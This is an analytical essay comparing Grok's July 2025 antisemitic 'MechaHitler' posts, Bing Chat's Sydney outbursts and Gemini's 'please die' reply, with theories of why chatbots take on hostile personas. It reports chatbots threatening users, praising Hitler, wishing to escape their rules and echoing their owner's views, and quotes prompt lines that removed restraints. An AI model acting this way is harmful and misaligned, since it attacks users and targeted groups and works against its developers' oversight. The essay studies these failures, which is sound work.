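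Grok's explanations of its own behaviour deserve little weight, because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of how its developer has configured it unless that information is in its training text or context. While the posts were appearing, Grok wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters". It called the MechaHitler name "pure satire". When it took back one of the Hitler posts, it blamed "an earlier model iteration", as *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports. After xAI had published its own explanation, Grok described itself as "an unwitting echo for extremist posts", which is close to what the company had written.

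### The shutdown and the first official responses

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok on X that afternoon. For a while the account answered requests with images and no text, and then it stopped producing images too. A post on the account that evening promised that xAI would remove the "inappropriate posts" and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The company did not describe this action, but the wording suggests a filter on finished replies.

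xAI probably deleted the "politically incorrect" line after it disabled Grok's replies. xAI says it disabled them at 3:13 PM Pacific (6:13 PM Eastern). Peters described the deletion as part of a Tuesday evening update and confirmed it in a note at 9:50 PM Eastern. If that order is right, deleting the line can't have stopped the posts.

Turkey and Poland reacted within days. Maginative reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, and that Poland announced it would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive comments about Polish politicians. American coverage of Grok's remarks about Hitler and Jewish surnames mostly left out these insults to foreign politicians. In the United States, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called Grok's output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". It had run a brief test and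 found Grok reproducing terms that extremists often use.

### The instructions that xAI blamed

In its apology, xAI traced the fault to "deprecated code", old code that a company has stopped using but not deleted. An update to the software that prepares Grok's input had reactivated this code, which then added a set of old instructions to what the model read. xAI blamed three of those instructions.

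| Instruction | What it would do to a reply |
|---|---|
| Be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | It removes a reason to soften an answer or refuse. It also names a group of people whom it is acceptable to offend. |
| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." | A reply to a sneering post becomes a sneering reply. In a thread full of antisemitic posts, Grok would take up their language and probably their assumptions. |
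| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and do not repeat its information | It discourages the assistant's usual disclaimers. Because Grok can't simply restate the post, it has to add something, and in a hateful thread the addition may go further than the post did. |

xAI's own account of the effects is fairly close to this. The company wrote that, besides making Grok go along with hate speech in a thread, the lines led it to set aside its "core values" to make a reply engaging. It considered the instruction to follow the tone and context especially harmful, because it put agreement with earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly or refusing.

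The same set contained several lines that xAI did not single out. One required Grok to mention any news or backstory related to a post, which would encourage it to connect posts to current events such as the floods. Another ruled out links and citations, so readers got accusations without a source to check. Grok was also supposed to make clear when it was guessing, but it did not do so when it identified the woman in the screenshot.

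One of the other lines, which xAI did not count among the causes, called Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI". The MechaHitler reply contains a similar phrase, "maximum based output", so the old instructions may well have supplied some of the character's vocabulary. The resemblance doesn't show that the line caused the hostility.

xAI says that it found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, an engineer removes one part of a system and checks whether the behaviour goes away. This is the right kind of test, and only xAI was able to run it on the system as it stood on 8 July. But the company did not publish the replies it got with and without each line, or say how often the hostile ones appeared. Nobody outside can tell whether removing a line ended the behaviour or only made it rarer.

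The explanation also exposed a gap in what xAI had published. Willison searched the history of the GitHub prompts for the "tell it like it is" line and did not find it. Journalists and researchers had therefore spent four days arguing about the wrong text, or at least an incomplete one. NPR and others had connected the posts with the "politically incorrect" line because it was the suspicious change they could see. Jeremy Blackburn and Alex Mahadevan, two researchers quoted by PBS (2025), did not know about the old instructions when they commented. Mahadevan's point that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" a chatbot's replies still fits xAI's later account.

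xAI deleted the appended instructions and rebuilt the system around them. It then tested the new version on simulations of the threads that had set off the hostile replies, and reported that the problem was gone. In its apology, the company also said that it tests changes to Grok against the range of "personas on X" before release. It did not explain why those tests had missed a fault that users found within hours.

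### Musk's explanations and the underlying model

Musk gave two explanations of his own, and neither quite matches xAI's. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This partly agrees with xAI's account, since an instruction to reflect the tone of a post would make Grok more compliant. But Musk stressed manipulation by users, which explains Grok's replies to the neo-Nazi accounts that goaded it much better than its replies with no obvious provocation.

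On 12 July, the day of the apology, Musk blamed the foundation model, the large, general model on which a company builds its products. In a post that Maginative reproduces, he complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model ...". He promised that xAI's next foundation model, which he called V7, would be much better.

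Musk's remark seems to conflict with xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The two statements are compatible if xAI meant only that it had not changed the model on 7 July. That narrow claim has some support, since xAI said that none of its other services using Grok models had been affected, and thezvi found that all reports agreed that the private Grok tab had behaved normally. Musk's remark is about what the model had already learned, and therefore about which characters a careless instruction could bring out.

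Musk expanded on this a day later, arguing that the internet contains a "vast mountain" of left-wing text and a smaller one of right-wing text, with little in the middle. On this view, a developer who pushes a model away from left-wing views will tend to push it into right-wing ones. He offered no measurements, and a shortage of moderate text would not by itself explain why a model pushed to the right would end up at Hitler.

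Other people suspected further training. Thezvi wrote on 9 July that he did not believe the "politically incorrect" line alone could have caused the posts, and that he was very confident it would have done nothing similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He thought xAI had probably fine-tuned Grok, perhaps on material from Musk's side of X. He did not yet know about the old instructions, which explain part of what puzzled him, though they may or may not have been enough to cause the posts. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, an unannounced early release. That would contradict xAI's claim about the model, but neither Ringer nor thezvi had direct evidence of what xAI had done.

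Roon, a pseudonymous poster whom thezvi quotes, said that a model becomes "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions" when its developer relies on a hidden prompt to change its politics. He said this happens because a prompt can't easily override the style and outlook that the model got from training. His description fits Grok's account, which praised Hitler and condemned him on the same day.

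The New York Times later tested how changes to the system prompt alone affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the interface that programmers use. They swapped in the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, which runs without these editorial prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

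The results show that a few lines of instruction can shift a model's stated opinions. The prompts did not change every answer, which gives Musk's complaint some support. But survey questions are very different from a thread full of people praising Nazis, so the test can't establish what caused the posts of 8 July.

xAI itself does not seem to have considered the "politically incorrect" line dangerous for long. According to The Decoder, the prompt for Grok 4 still permitted such statements after the company had removed the permission from Grok 3. By 15 July the line was back in the public account's prompt as well.

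### Grok 4 and the surname Hitler

Within days of Grok 4's launch, users asked Grok 4 Heavy, the version that cost $300 a month, for its surname, and it answered "Hitler". Field, in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, reports that xAI attributed this to coverage of the earlier posts. xAI said the chatbot, which has no surname, searched the internet for one and found "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'"

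This answer is unusually easy to trace. The question about Grok's surname was harmless, and xAI's explanation did not involve the old instructions. Grok's posts of 8 July had produced news stories and jokes. A few days later, a search brought these into the context, and the model treated them as facts about itself. A persona breakdown can therefore leave behind text that helps to bring back part of the character. Only the name is known to have returned here, which is much less serious than a return of the tirades.

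xAI disclosed a related fault at the same time. If a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match them. The Decoder quotes a line from the model's written reasoning about American immigration policy: "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration." Grok 4 did not do this when someone asked it for the best type of mango. Its system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, so the model had apparently inferred from its maker's name whose views it ought to hold.

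xAI addressed both faults by changing the prompt, and Willison (2025) published the new lines. One required Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another covered questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. In it, xAI instructed the model that outside sources on these subjects "cannot be trusted" and that it should represent "the identity you already know" and avoid searching X or the web when answering such questions. xAI later added "even when asked" to the end of that instruction.

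## The two cases compared, and the companies' explanations

Bing Chat and Grok both turned hostile while still working as tools for finding information, and both called themselves by a name other than the product's. The two episodes differ in most other respects.

| | Bing Chat, February 2023 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Questions about its rules, feelings or mistakes, and disputes over facts | Questions in public threads, some neutral and some from neo-Nazi accounts, after changes to Grok's instructions |
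| Speed of onset | Anywhere from the first reply to late in a two-hour conversation | As early as the first reply; the worst posts came within a day of the code update |
| Retrieved text | Articles and posts about the chatbot came before some outbursts, and a new search often ended one | Posts in the thread supplied subjects and phrases; a later web search brought back the name Hitler |
| Target of the hostility | Mostly the user in the conversation | Mostly people outside the exchange, above all Jews |
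| What the persona said about itself | It was Sydney, had feelings and wanted to be free of its rules | It was "MechaHitler" and "truth-seeking"; later, the name was satire |
| Setting | Private chats, which some users published | Public replies on X, while the private version behaved normally |
| Repair | A five-turn limit and stricter instructions, which made Sydney harder to elicit | xAI disabled the replies and then removed the old instructions |

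### Which differences matter

The timing is much stronger evidence that instructions caused the breakdown in Grok than in Bing Chat. xAI changed Grok's instructions, and its posts became far worse within hours. Microsoft never pointed to a comparable change. Its chatbot had already been hostile to a tester in November 2022, so the cause was probably present before the public launch.

Grok's private tab provides a rough comparison group for the public account. If the same model ran in both places, the model alone was not enough to produce the posts. But the public account also differed from the private tab in having the old instructions and reading other people's threads. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot on X, found that 79.8 per cent of prompts were replies within existing threads, so the public Grok usually starts from text that strangers have written. It also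 found that 76.8 per cent of users prompted Grok only once, so most never had the kind of long session that Microsoft blamed for Bing Chat's behaviour.

The chatbots' targets are relevant to whether either had a latent goal. Bing Chat threatened a man who had published its rules and complained about reporters who had criticised it, which is roughly how an agent protecting itself might behave. Grok gained nothing by praising Hitler, which led xAI to shut down its replies. But each chatbot was hostile about the subject users raised, and people kept asking Bing Chat about itself, whereas users on X asked Grok about politics.

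The two names are weaker evidence of a hidden self than they look, because neither chatbot invented its own. Microsoft's system prompt contained the name "Sydney", and a user apparently offered "MechaHitler" as one of two names. Grok's descriptions of itself also changed quickly. WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) reports that Grok described itself as "neutral and truth-seeking" while it repeated antisemitic tropes. Within days, according to The Intercept (2025), it was denying that the incident had happened.

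### The case that instructions and inputs are enough

One reason to doubt that either chatbot had a hidden character or goal is that people prompted much of the behavior. xAI instructed Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people, and neo-Nazi accounts then sent it posts. Bing Chat listed dark wishes after Roose asked for them, and von Hagen's question had already presented its rules and his safety as being in conflict.

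The New York Times test of Grok's old prompts shows how directly an instruction can change an answer. One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. The Decoder reports that Grok's version of 16 May declined to answer "without neutral statistics". After xAI added the "politically incorrect" line, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The added line can explain this change even if Grok held no such opinion in May.

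The repairs seem to support the same conclusion. Microsoft shortened the sessions and tightened the instructions, xAI deleted a block of text, and in both cases the behaviour became less common without any announced change to the model. Sydney's wish for freedom does not look much like a settled aim, since it went away when conversations had to stop after five turns.

This last argument is weaker than it seems, because the other explanations also predict that the repairs would work. A short session would cut off a simulated character that needs time to develop, and would give a latent goal less opportunity to appear. Deleting the permission to offend could suppress a character that the permission had brought out. Distinguishing the explanations requires checking whether the instructions and inputs account for what the chatbots wrote.

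### Where the content came from

If xAI had given the three lines it blamed to a person hired to run a company's social media account, that person might have been blunt and answered rude posts rudely. Very few people would have concluded that they should recommend Hitler. The published "politically incorrect" line allowed even less, because it required evidence.

The thread can fill some of this gap. When a user under Torba's post asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", the question already suggested much of the answer. The attack on "Cindy Steinberg" is harder to explain. According to a Gizmodo report that Gruber quotes, the user had asked only "who is this lady?" about a photo, without giving a surname or mentioning Jews. The hostility might have come from earlier posts in the thread, but if it didn't, Grok added it.

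In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read says a badly phrased prompt and new training data probably both contributed, and suggests that Grok may also have been trying to be like Elon Musk. Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions without being instructed to, which gives this suggestion some support. But Grok 4 is a newer model, and imitating Musk would explain Grok's political leanings better than it would explain the name MechaHitler, which comes from a video-game robot.

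Bing Chat did not do what its instructions asked. Microsoft wanted it to be positive and engaging, and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* reports that its prompt required it to "respectfully decline" to make jokes that could hurt a group of people. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can respond unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions from the platform or the user. This may partly explain what happened to von Hagen, but it doesn't explain what happened to the *Avatar* user, who only wanted the time of a film.

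Microsoft's explanation relies on users' inputs, and it fits nearly every case only if those inputs include retrieved pages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. Every reply from a language model depends on its context, so this broad version of the explanation could never turn out to be wrong. It is also compatible with explanations based on simulated characters or latent goals.

A narrower version is that the replies were roughly what a reasonable reader would expect from the instructions and the users' messages. The list of dark wishes that Bing Chat gave Roose fits this version, and so does Grok's reply under Torba's post. Bing Chat's demand that the *Avatar* user apologise does not fit, nor do its declarations of love after Roose had asked it to change the subject.

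### The same words given to different models

If Grok's instructions were enough to cause its posts, other models given the same instructions and threads should produce similar ones. No one appears to have published such a test, and the Times tried Grok's prompts only on Grok. Thezvi's prediction that the "politically incorrect" line would have been harmless in rival chatbots therefore remains untested.

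The experiment would not be difficult to design. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash under default, sarcastic and cold system prompts, which produced 90,000 replies. Because the users' lines never changed, the experimenters could attribute differences in a model's style to its prompt. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tried 25 personas on four models and judged the results under 5,568 conditions. A similar trial for Grok would replay the threads of 8 July many times to several companies' models, with and without each line of instructions that xAI blamed. If all the models praised Hitler, the instructions and threads would be enough to explain Grok's replies, but if only Grok did, its training would have to be part of the explanation.

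Some less direct comparisons suggest that the model matters a good deal. CNN's Hadas Gold asked several chatbots to adopt a white nationalist tone and say whether people should be careful around Jews. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* quotes her as saying that Grok, like the others, recognised the subject as sensitive, but "it ignored those warnings". Grok then called Jews "the ultimate string-pullers". CNN repeated the experiment several times, but the test was still small, and the instruction came from a user and explicitly asked for bigotry.

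The Anti-Defamation League ran a much larger comparison, with more than 25,000 items according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. It scored six models on how well they detected and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford* reports that Grok scored 21 out of 100 and Claude scored highest, at 80. Failing to correct a bigoted document is a milder fault than writing one, so the scores are weak evidence of how readily each model would have turned into MechaHitler. Grok did well on the survey questions but much worse on open-ended tasks, which is a reason to be careful with the Times test, since it used only survey questions.

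Even within Grok, the same instructions did not affect all answers the same way. According to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third of the answers had moved to the left by 11 July, mostly on social issues, although xAI was plainly not asking for that.

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts that ChatGPT's first system prompt opened with only the statement that "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI". Bing Chat had far more detailed instructions about its manner and behaved far worse, so a shortage of polite instructions can't explain the contrast. Differences in the models or their training could, as could Bing Chat's ability to search the web.

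*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured something close to the fault that xAI described. The researcher held conversations about abortion as simulated users with different political identities, and later asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns mirrored the identity that the user had shown on abortion. The study tested Grok 4.3, a much later release than the model behind the July 2025 posts. The earlier model may have had a similar tendency, in which case an instruction to reflect the tone of a post would have strengthened it.

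### Gemini's reply of November 2024

On 13 November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini asked a student to die, though no one has identified any hostile instruction or provocation. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) reports that Vidhay Reddy, a student in Michigan, had been asking about the problems older adults face in earning money after retirement. Reddy then asked Gemini to verify a fact. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* prints the reply, which began "This is for you, human", called Reddy a burden on society and "a stain on the universe", and ended "Please die. Please."

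Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. The reply was unrelated to the question, but it was coherent. It was grammatical, addressed a human reader, and was contemptuous throughout. The contempt also continued into another turn. According to PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm*, when a user answered "But I don't want to", Gemini drafted a response saying that the user's death "would be best for everyone".

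By then the context contained a hostile speech, so more hostility was a likely continuation. This can't explain the first hostile reply. Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die* describes the earlier messages as ordinary research queries and directs readers to the full conversation. Google may have given Gemini instructions that the public has not seen, but if those alone had caused the reply, many other users should have received something similar. Google called the reply "an isolated incident specific to this conversation".

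The homework was about ageing, which may have played some part. People use the phrase "burden on society" about the old, so the topic could have made such language slightly more likely. This is a guess, and many students must have asked chatbots about ageing without receiving threats.

Chance is another part of the answer. Because the software draws each token at random, even a very unlikely reply will eventually appear. Google has not published the real figures, but as an illustration, if a chatbot wrote 100 million replies a day, a reply with a probability of one in a billion would appear about every ten days. Chance can explain why the reply appeared on that particular day, but not why Gemini had learned to give it any appreciable probability after a question about retirement.

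Gemini's reply therefore counts against the view that instructions and provocation explain every such outburst. It also gives little support to the theory of latent goals, because a single reply can't show that an aim is steady across contexts.

### What the public record lacks

None of the three companies has published how often its chatbot produced hostile replies. Members of Congress wrote to Musk on 21 July 2025 that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope "over 100 times in the span of an hour", according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) on Senator Hickenlooper's website. They did not say how many replies Grok posted in that hour, so the figure could reflect an almost complete failure (100 of 200 replies) or a rare one (100 of 100,000). They also asked xAI whether its tests before the July update had shown signs of antisemitism. Results from such tests would let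 outsiders compare Grok's behaviour in testing with its posts of 8 July.

*Asking Grok* classified only 0.4 per cent of the prompts it studied as harassment. This figure describes users' prompts, so it can't substitute for the missing rate of hostile replies. But it suggests that a fault that needed deliberate goading would rarely appear in ordinary use. The fault could then appear suddenly when a crowd began goading the chatbot, as happened under Torba's post.

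Complete conversations are also scarce. Many of Grok's posts survive only in screenshots, often without the preceding thread. Researchers have since built *@GrokSet* (2026), a large collection of public exchanges with Grok, but they released only the posts' identification numbers. Anyone who uses the collection must fetch the text from X, where deleted posts are no longer available. This protects users' privacy but excludes the replies that xAI took down.

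People's preference for sharing shocking replies may also make both personas look more unified in the surviving record than they were. A reply is more shocking when the chatbot uses a name, expresses a grudge and keeps a consistent voice. If Bing Chat or Grok also produced a lot of incoherent hostility, few people would have posted it.

Without the models' weights, the numbers set during training, outsiders can't rerun these conversations or see what was happening inside the model. They also struggle to tell whether a change in a chatbot's behavior came from new instructions or new training. Experts consulted by The American Prospect (2025) agreed that Musk was almost certainly retraining Grok with RLHF, changing its system prompt, or doing both. *Don't Change My View* (2025) offers a statistical test that can detect ideological shifts in a chatbot's answers without access to the weights,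 but the test would not identify the cause of a shift.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* ran into the same difficulty. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the first test question about abortion. That July, Grok 4.3 took one for 34 per cent of strongly liberal users. The researcher could not tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident while training for something else. Outsiders can no longer query Grok 3, which most likely wrote the July 2025 posts, so they can't give it the three lines blamed for those posts.

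## The view that the model plays characters from its training text

Neither company's instructions asked for threats, declarations of love or praise of Hitler. One possible source is the training text, which is full of people and machines who talk like this. Soon after Bing Chat's launch, Karnofsky wrote in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* that his best guess was that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". He thought this more likely than that it had developed its own goals, because what he knew of its training gave it little opportunity to do so. He had no access to Bing Chat and was relying on tweets and articles. He also warned that acting out a story could itself be dangerous, and he found it disturbing that nobody could clearly explain the behaviour.

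### A simulator and its characters

Later versions of this view build on *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Janus distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and things its text describes. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam. If she fails, the result reflects her own knowledge, and another student under the same laws may pass. On this view, a threat from Bing Chat should be attributed to Sydney, a simulacrum, and is poor evidence of what the model wants or whether it wants anything.

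Janus thinks a base model wants nothing, because pre-training doesn't reward it for steering events. The model predicts the next token of a page that somebody has already written. Its guesses never become part of that page, and training never scores it on their consequences. Janus uses this argument against Gwern's loose suggestion that the model is an agent that cares only about playing roles. Such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict and resist being switched off, and janus had seen no evidence of one.

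A good predictor can also simulate characters with any aims, at any level of competence up to its own. Janus calls this the "prediction orthogonality thesis". The same model will write the burglar's part in a scene or the detective's, and either character can lose if the story seems to be heading that way.

The argument is strongest for base models. Reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, scores a model on text it has produced, so a chatbot with a lot of RLHF could learn to pursue a goal. Janus also assumes that pre-training produces a pure predictor with no other goal, but leaves open whether it does. If Gwern was right that Microsoft skipped RLHF, Bing Chat was fairly close to the systems janus had in mind. Grok in 2025 was probably further from them.

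In *You've never talked to a language model*, published five days after Roose's conversation, Schmidt (2023) compared the model to an author. He pointed out that it in effect predicts both sides of the conversation, although the software lets it write only the AI's lines. On this view, Sydney is a fictional character like Hamlet, whose wants we can describe without thinking that he exists.

In the *Avatar* quarrel, Bing Chat wrote a line for the user when it offered them a ready-made apology to give. Schmidt's point also helps explain the conversation with Roose. The chatbot told him that he was unhappily married and loved Sydney. This was wrong about Roose, but it is what the second character in that kind of love story would feel.

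In their 2023 *Nature* paper on role play, Shanahan and colleagues extend their point about twenty questions to characters. Several characters may fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some out or makes them less likely.

### How one hostile line leads to another

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this narrowing works. Suppose at the start of a conversation the chatbot's lines could come from one of three characters: a helpful assistant (97 per cent), a blunt contrarian (2 per cent) or an extremist troll (1 per cent). The chance that a line is hostile is 1 per cent for the helpful assistant, 20 per cent for the contrarian and 50 per cent for the troll.

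Now a hostile line appears. To update each character's share, multiply it by the chance that the character would have written such a line:

- assistant: 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097
- contrarian: 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0040
- troll: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0050

These add up to 0.0187, and dividing each by that total gives the new shares. A second hostile line repeats the calculation from there.

| | Helpful assistant | Blunt contrarian | Extremist troll | Chance that the next line is hostile |
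|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 97% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| After one hostile line | 52% | 21% | 27% | 18% |
| After two hostile lines | 3% | 24% | 74% | 42% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

After one hostile line, the model is still most likely playing the helpful assistant, since even a helpful character occasionally snaps, but after a second hostile line this is very unlikely.

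The model's own replies are enough to cause this. In this example, the model's first line is hostile without any provocation in about 2 conversations in 100, and the chance of another hostile line then rises almost tenfold. If the user argues or pleads, the conversation looks even more like a quarrel. Starting a new conversation puts the assistant back at 97 per cent.

The troll in this example is polite half the time, so a polite line is only weak evidence that the character is not the troll. It takes about six polite lines to cancel the evidence from one hostile line.

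Text that the model reads before its first reply can have the same effect. Suppose Grok is answering a kind of thread that appears ten times as often around contrarians as around helpful assistants, and thirty times as often around trolls. The starting shares become roughly 66 per cent for helpful assistants, 14 per cent for contrarians and 20 per cent for trolls, and the chance of a hostile first line rises from 2 to 14 per cent. This may explain why Grok turned hostile so fast under some posts, and how Bing Chat could threaten von Hagen in its first reply after finding what he had written about it. The slower build-up fits the *Avatar* quarrel and Roose's conversation better.

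The calculation describes how a good predictor should behave, however it works internally. Nobody has found a list of characters with percentages inside a chatbot, and real models track far more than hostility.

### Sydney and MechaHitler as familiar characters

Much of what Bing Chat wrote to Roose fits the two roles that Shanahan and colleagues mention, the rogue AI and the rejected lover. Roose's questions about a shadow self suit the rogue AI, and the talk of trust and secrets suits the rejected lover.

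*Waluigi Effect*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes purported screenshots from the same month. In them, someone asked Bing Chat for a story about itself, and it wrote about a Sydney bound by rules who "wanted to be free". Its confession to Roose was much the same, but this was clearly fiction. If the screenshots are genuine, there seems to be little reason to treat the confession as more revealing than the story.

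Marks and colleagues tested where such confessions come from. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded any such aim. The model completed the phrase with the secret goal that AIs usually have in the text it learned from. Roose's request for specific dark wishes similarly prompted the chatbot to supply them, although he also gave it room to decline, and at first it did.

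The quarrels draw less on science fiction. Readers of web forums will recognize someone who is wrong about a date, refuses to back down and accuses the other person of wasting everybody's time. The chatbot sounded more like a film villain in its reply to Deepa Gupta in November 2022, before any press coverage had portrayed Sydney as sinister. By February, web searches were bringing up articles that described Bing Chat as unstable or vulnerable, which would have made it easier for the model to keep playing that character.

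Grok's voice came from a different character, the online provocateur who says something vile and then claims to be joking. "Every damn time", "based" and the joke about the mustache are typical of that character, as is Grok's claim that the MechaHitler name was satire. Grok also added the words "efficient, unyielding" to the name, as a video game might when introducing its final boss.

This view also helps explain why Grok went so much further than a person with the same instructions would have. A model that predicts text continues a description with the kind of text that tends to follow it in the training data. A fair number of the accounts that advertise how little they care about offending people probably go much further than causing offense. This is a guess, because no one has checked it in Grok's training data, which xAI has not released.

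Grok also did not stick to one character. Within a few days, it blamed Trump and Musk for flood deaths, praised Hitler and condemned him. This is easier to explain if the model continues each thread as whichever character seems to belong there than if it has a single hidden personality. However, an instruction to match the tone of every post would lead to much the same behavior.

### What fills in the Assistant

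Janus was writing about characters in general. nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025) is about the one character that is supposed to appear by default, the AI assistant. Its central idea is that developers started with a very sparse description of this character and left the model to work out the rest, partly from whatever people were writing about chatbots.

Bing Chat's leaked instructions fit this description. They included a name, some adjectives and a set of rules, but not how such a character would react to being called a liar. Grok 4 is an even clearer case because it had no surname, although it filled that gap from a web search and not from its training text. Either way, the chatbot's description of itself came partly from what people had written about it.

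If this is right, writing about misbehaving chatbots could help produce more of them. In a reply to the essay, janus imagined models trained on so much text about Sydney that they tend to play Sydney whenever they act as a chatbot. A developer might respond by penalising every mention of the name. The model would retain the story but be trained to conceal it, and the concealment could spread to other subjects. Janus would prefer a model that can discuss Sydney openly and explain how it differs from Sydney.

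Hubinger liked the essay but thought this effect was small. In a toy model with one good persona and one bad one, he guessed that extra discussion of AI misbehaviour might shift the balance by "a couple bits", while post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. Each bit doubles the odds, so two bits would raise the troll's probability in the calculation above from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

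There is some evidence that descriptions of AI in the training text affect how a model behaves. In a 2026 experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and others added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training data, and the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The effect can therefore survive post-training, at least in the amount these researchers used. In an older experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

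Richard Ngo and Chris Leong, also replying to nostalgebraist, questioned how unusual or lasting the gap is. Ngo argued that people build themselves the same way. A child, for example, may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and fill in the details later. Leong noted that developers now write much more detailed specifications of how a model should behave, which leaves less for the model to invent.

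The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, is the most developed version of the view. They claim that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and imaginary AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, predicting what a chatbot will do mostly requires knowing what the Assistant is like. They say that none of these ideas is original to them and credit janus, Shanahan and nostalgebraist, among others.

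Their main addition is a rule for predicting the effects of training. If training rewards a model for giving reply y to prompt x, the rule is to ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and to expect the Assistant to become more like that character. They use the rule to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly much more widely.

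Supporters of this view also point to human traits that nobody would have trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person and was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Such slips are to be expected if the Assistant is a character built largely from human ones.

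Measurements inside models also support this view. Certain activation patterns appear when a model processes ordinary text about sarcastic or secretive people, and strengthening those patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, which measures how Assistant-like a model's current character is, already exists in base models. But Marks and colleagues concede that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, in which case the evidence would make the theory look better than it is.

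The training rule suggests one reason why, as Musk complained, it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler. If a developer trains a model on examples that few people except far-right posters would write, the model should also pick up those posters' other habits, including some the developer never wanted. This would fit thezvi's suspicion about fine-tuning on posts from Musk's side of X, though there is still no direct evidence for it.

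### The Waluigi effect

Some supporters of the simulator view went further and argued that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Nardo (2023) makes this claim in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. The effect is named after Waluigi, the spiteful counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games.

Nardo's example is a chatbot called Bob whose prompt makes him declare that he hates croissants. Someone who read that declaration in a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves them, because people rarely announce such rules unless somebody is breaking them. Likewise, a forum that bans talk of pink elephants has presumably had trouble with people discussing them. The model has learned from such novels and forums, so it gives some probability to both a Bob who hates croissants and a Bob who secretly loves them.

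Another argument is that it takes a lot of text to explain what politeness, honesty or racism is, but very little to say whether a character has more or less of it. Once training has specified a polite, honest, unprejudiced assistant, a rude, lying bigot takes little more to describe, because only the direction of each trait has to change. Fiction also supports this view, since it usually pairs a kind hero with a cruel enemy. Nardo notes that anyone who has met the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* could more or less predict Cruella De Vil.

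Nardo then makes a bolder conjecture, that long conversations tend to end with the model playing the evil twin. The evil twin can pretend to be the hero, so no number of polite lines can rule it out. But the hero never acts like the evil twin, so a single villainous line rules out the hero for good.

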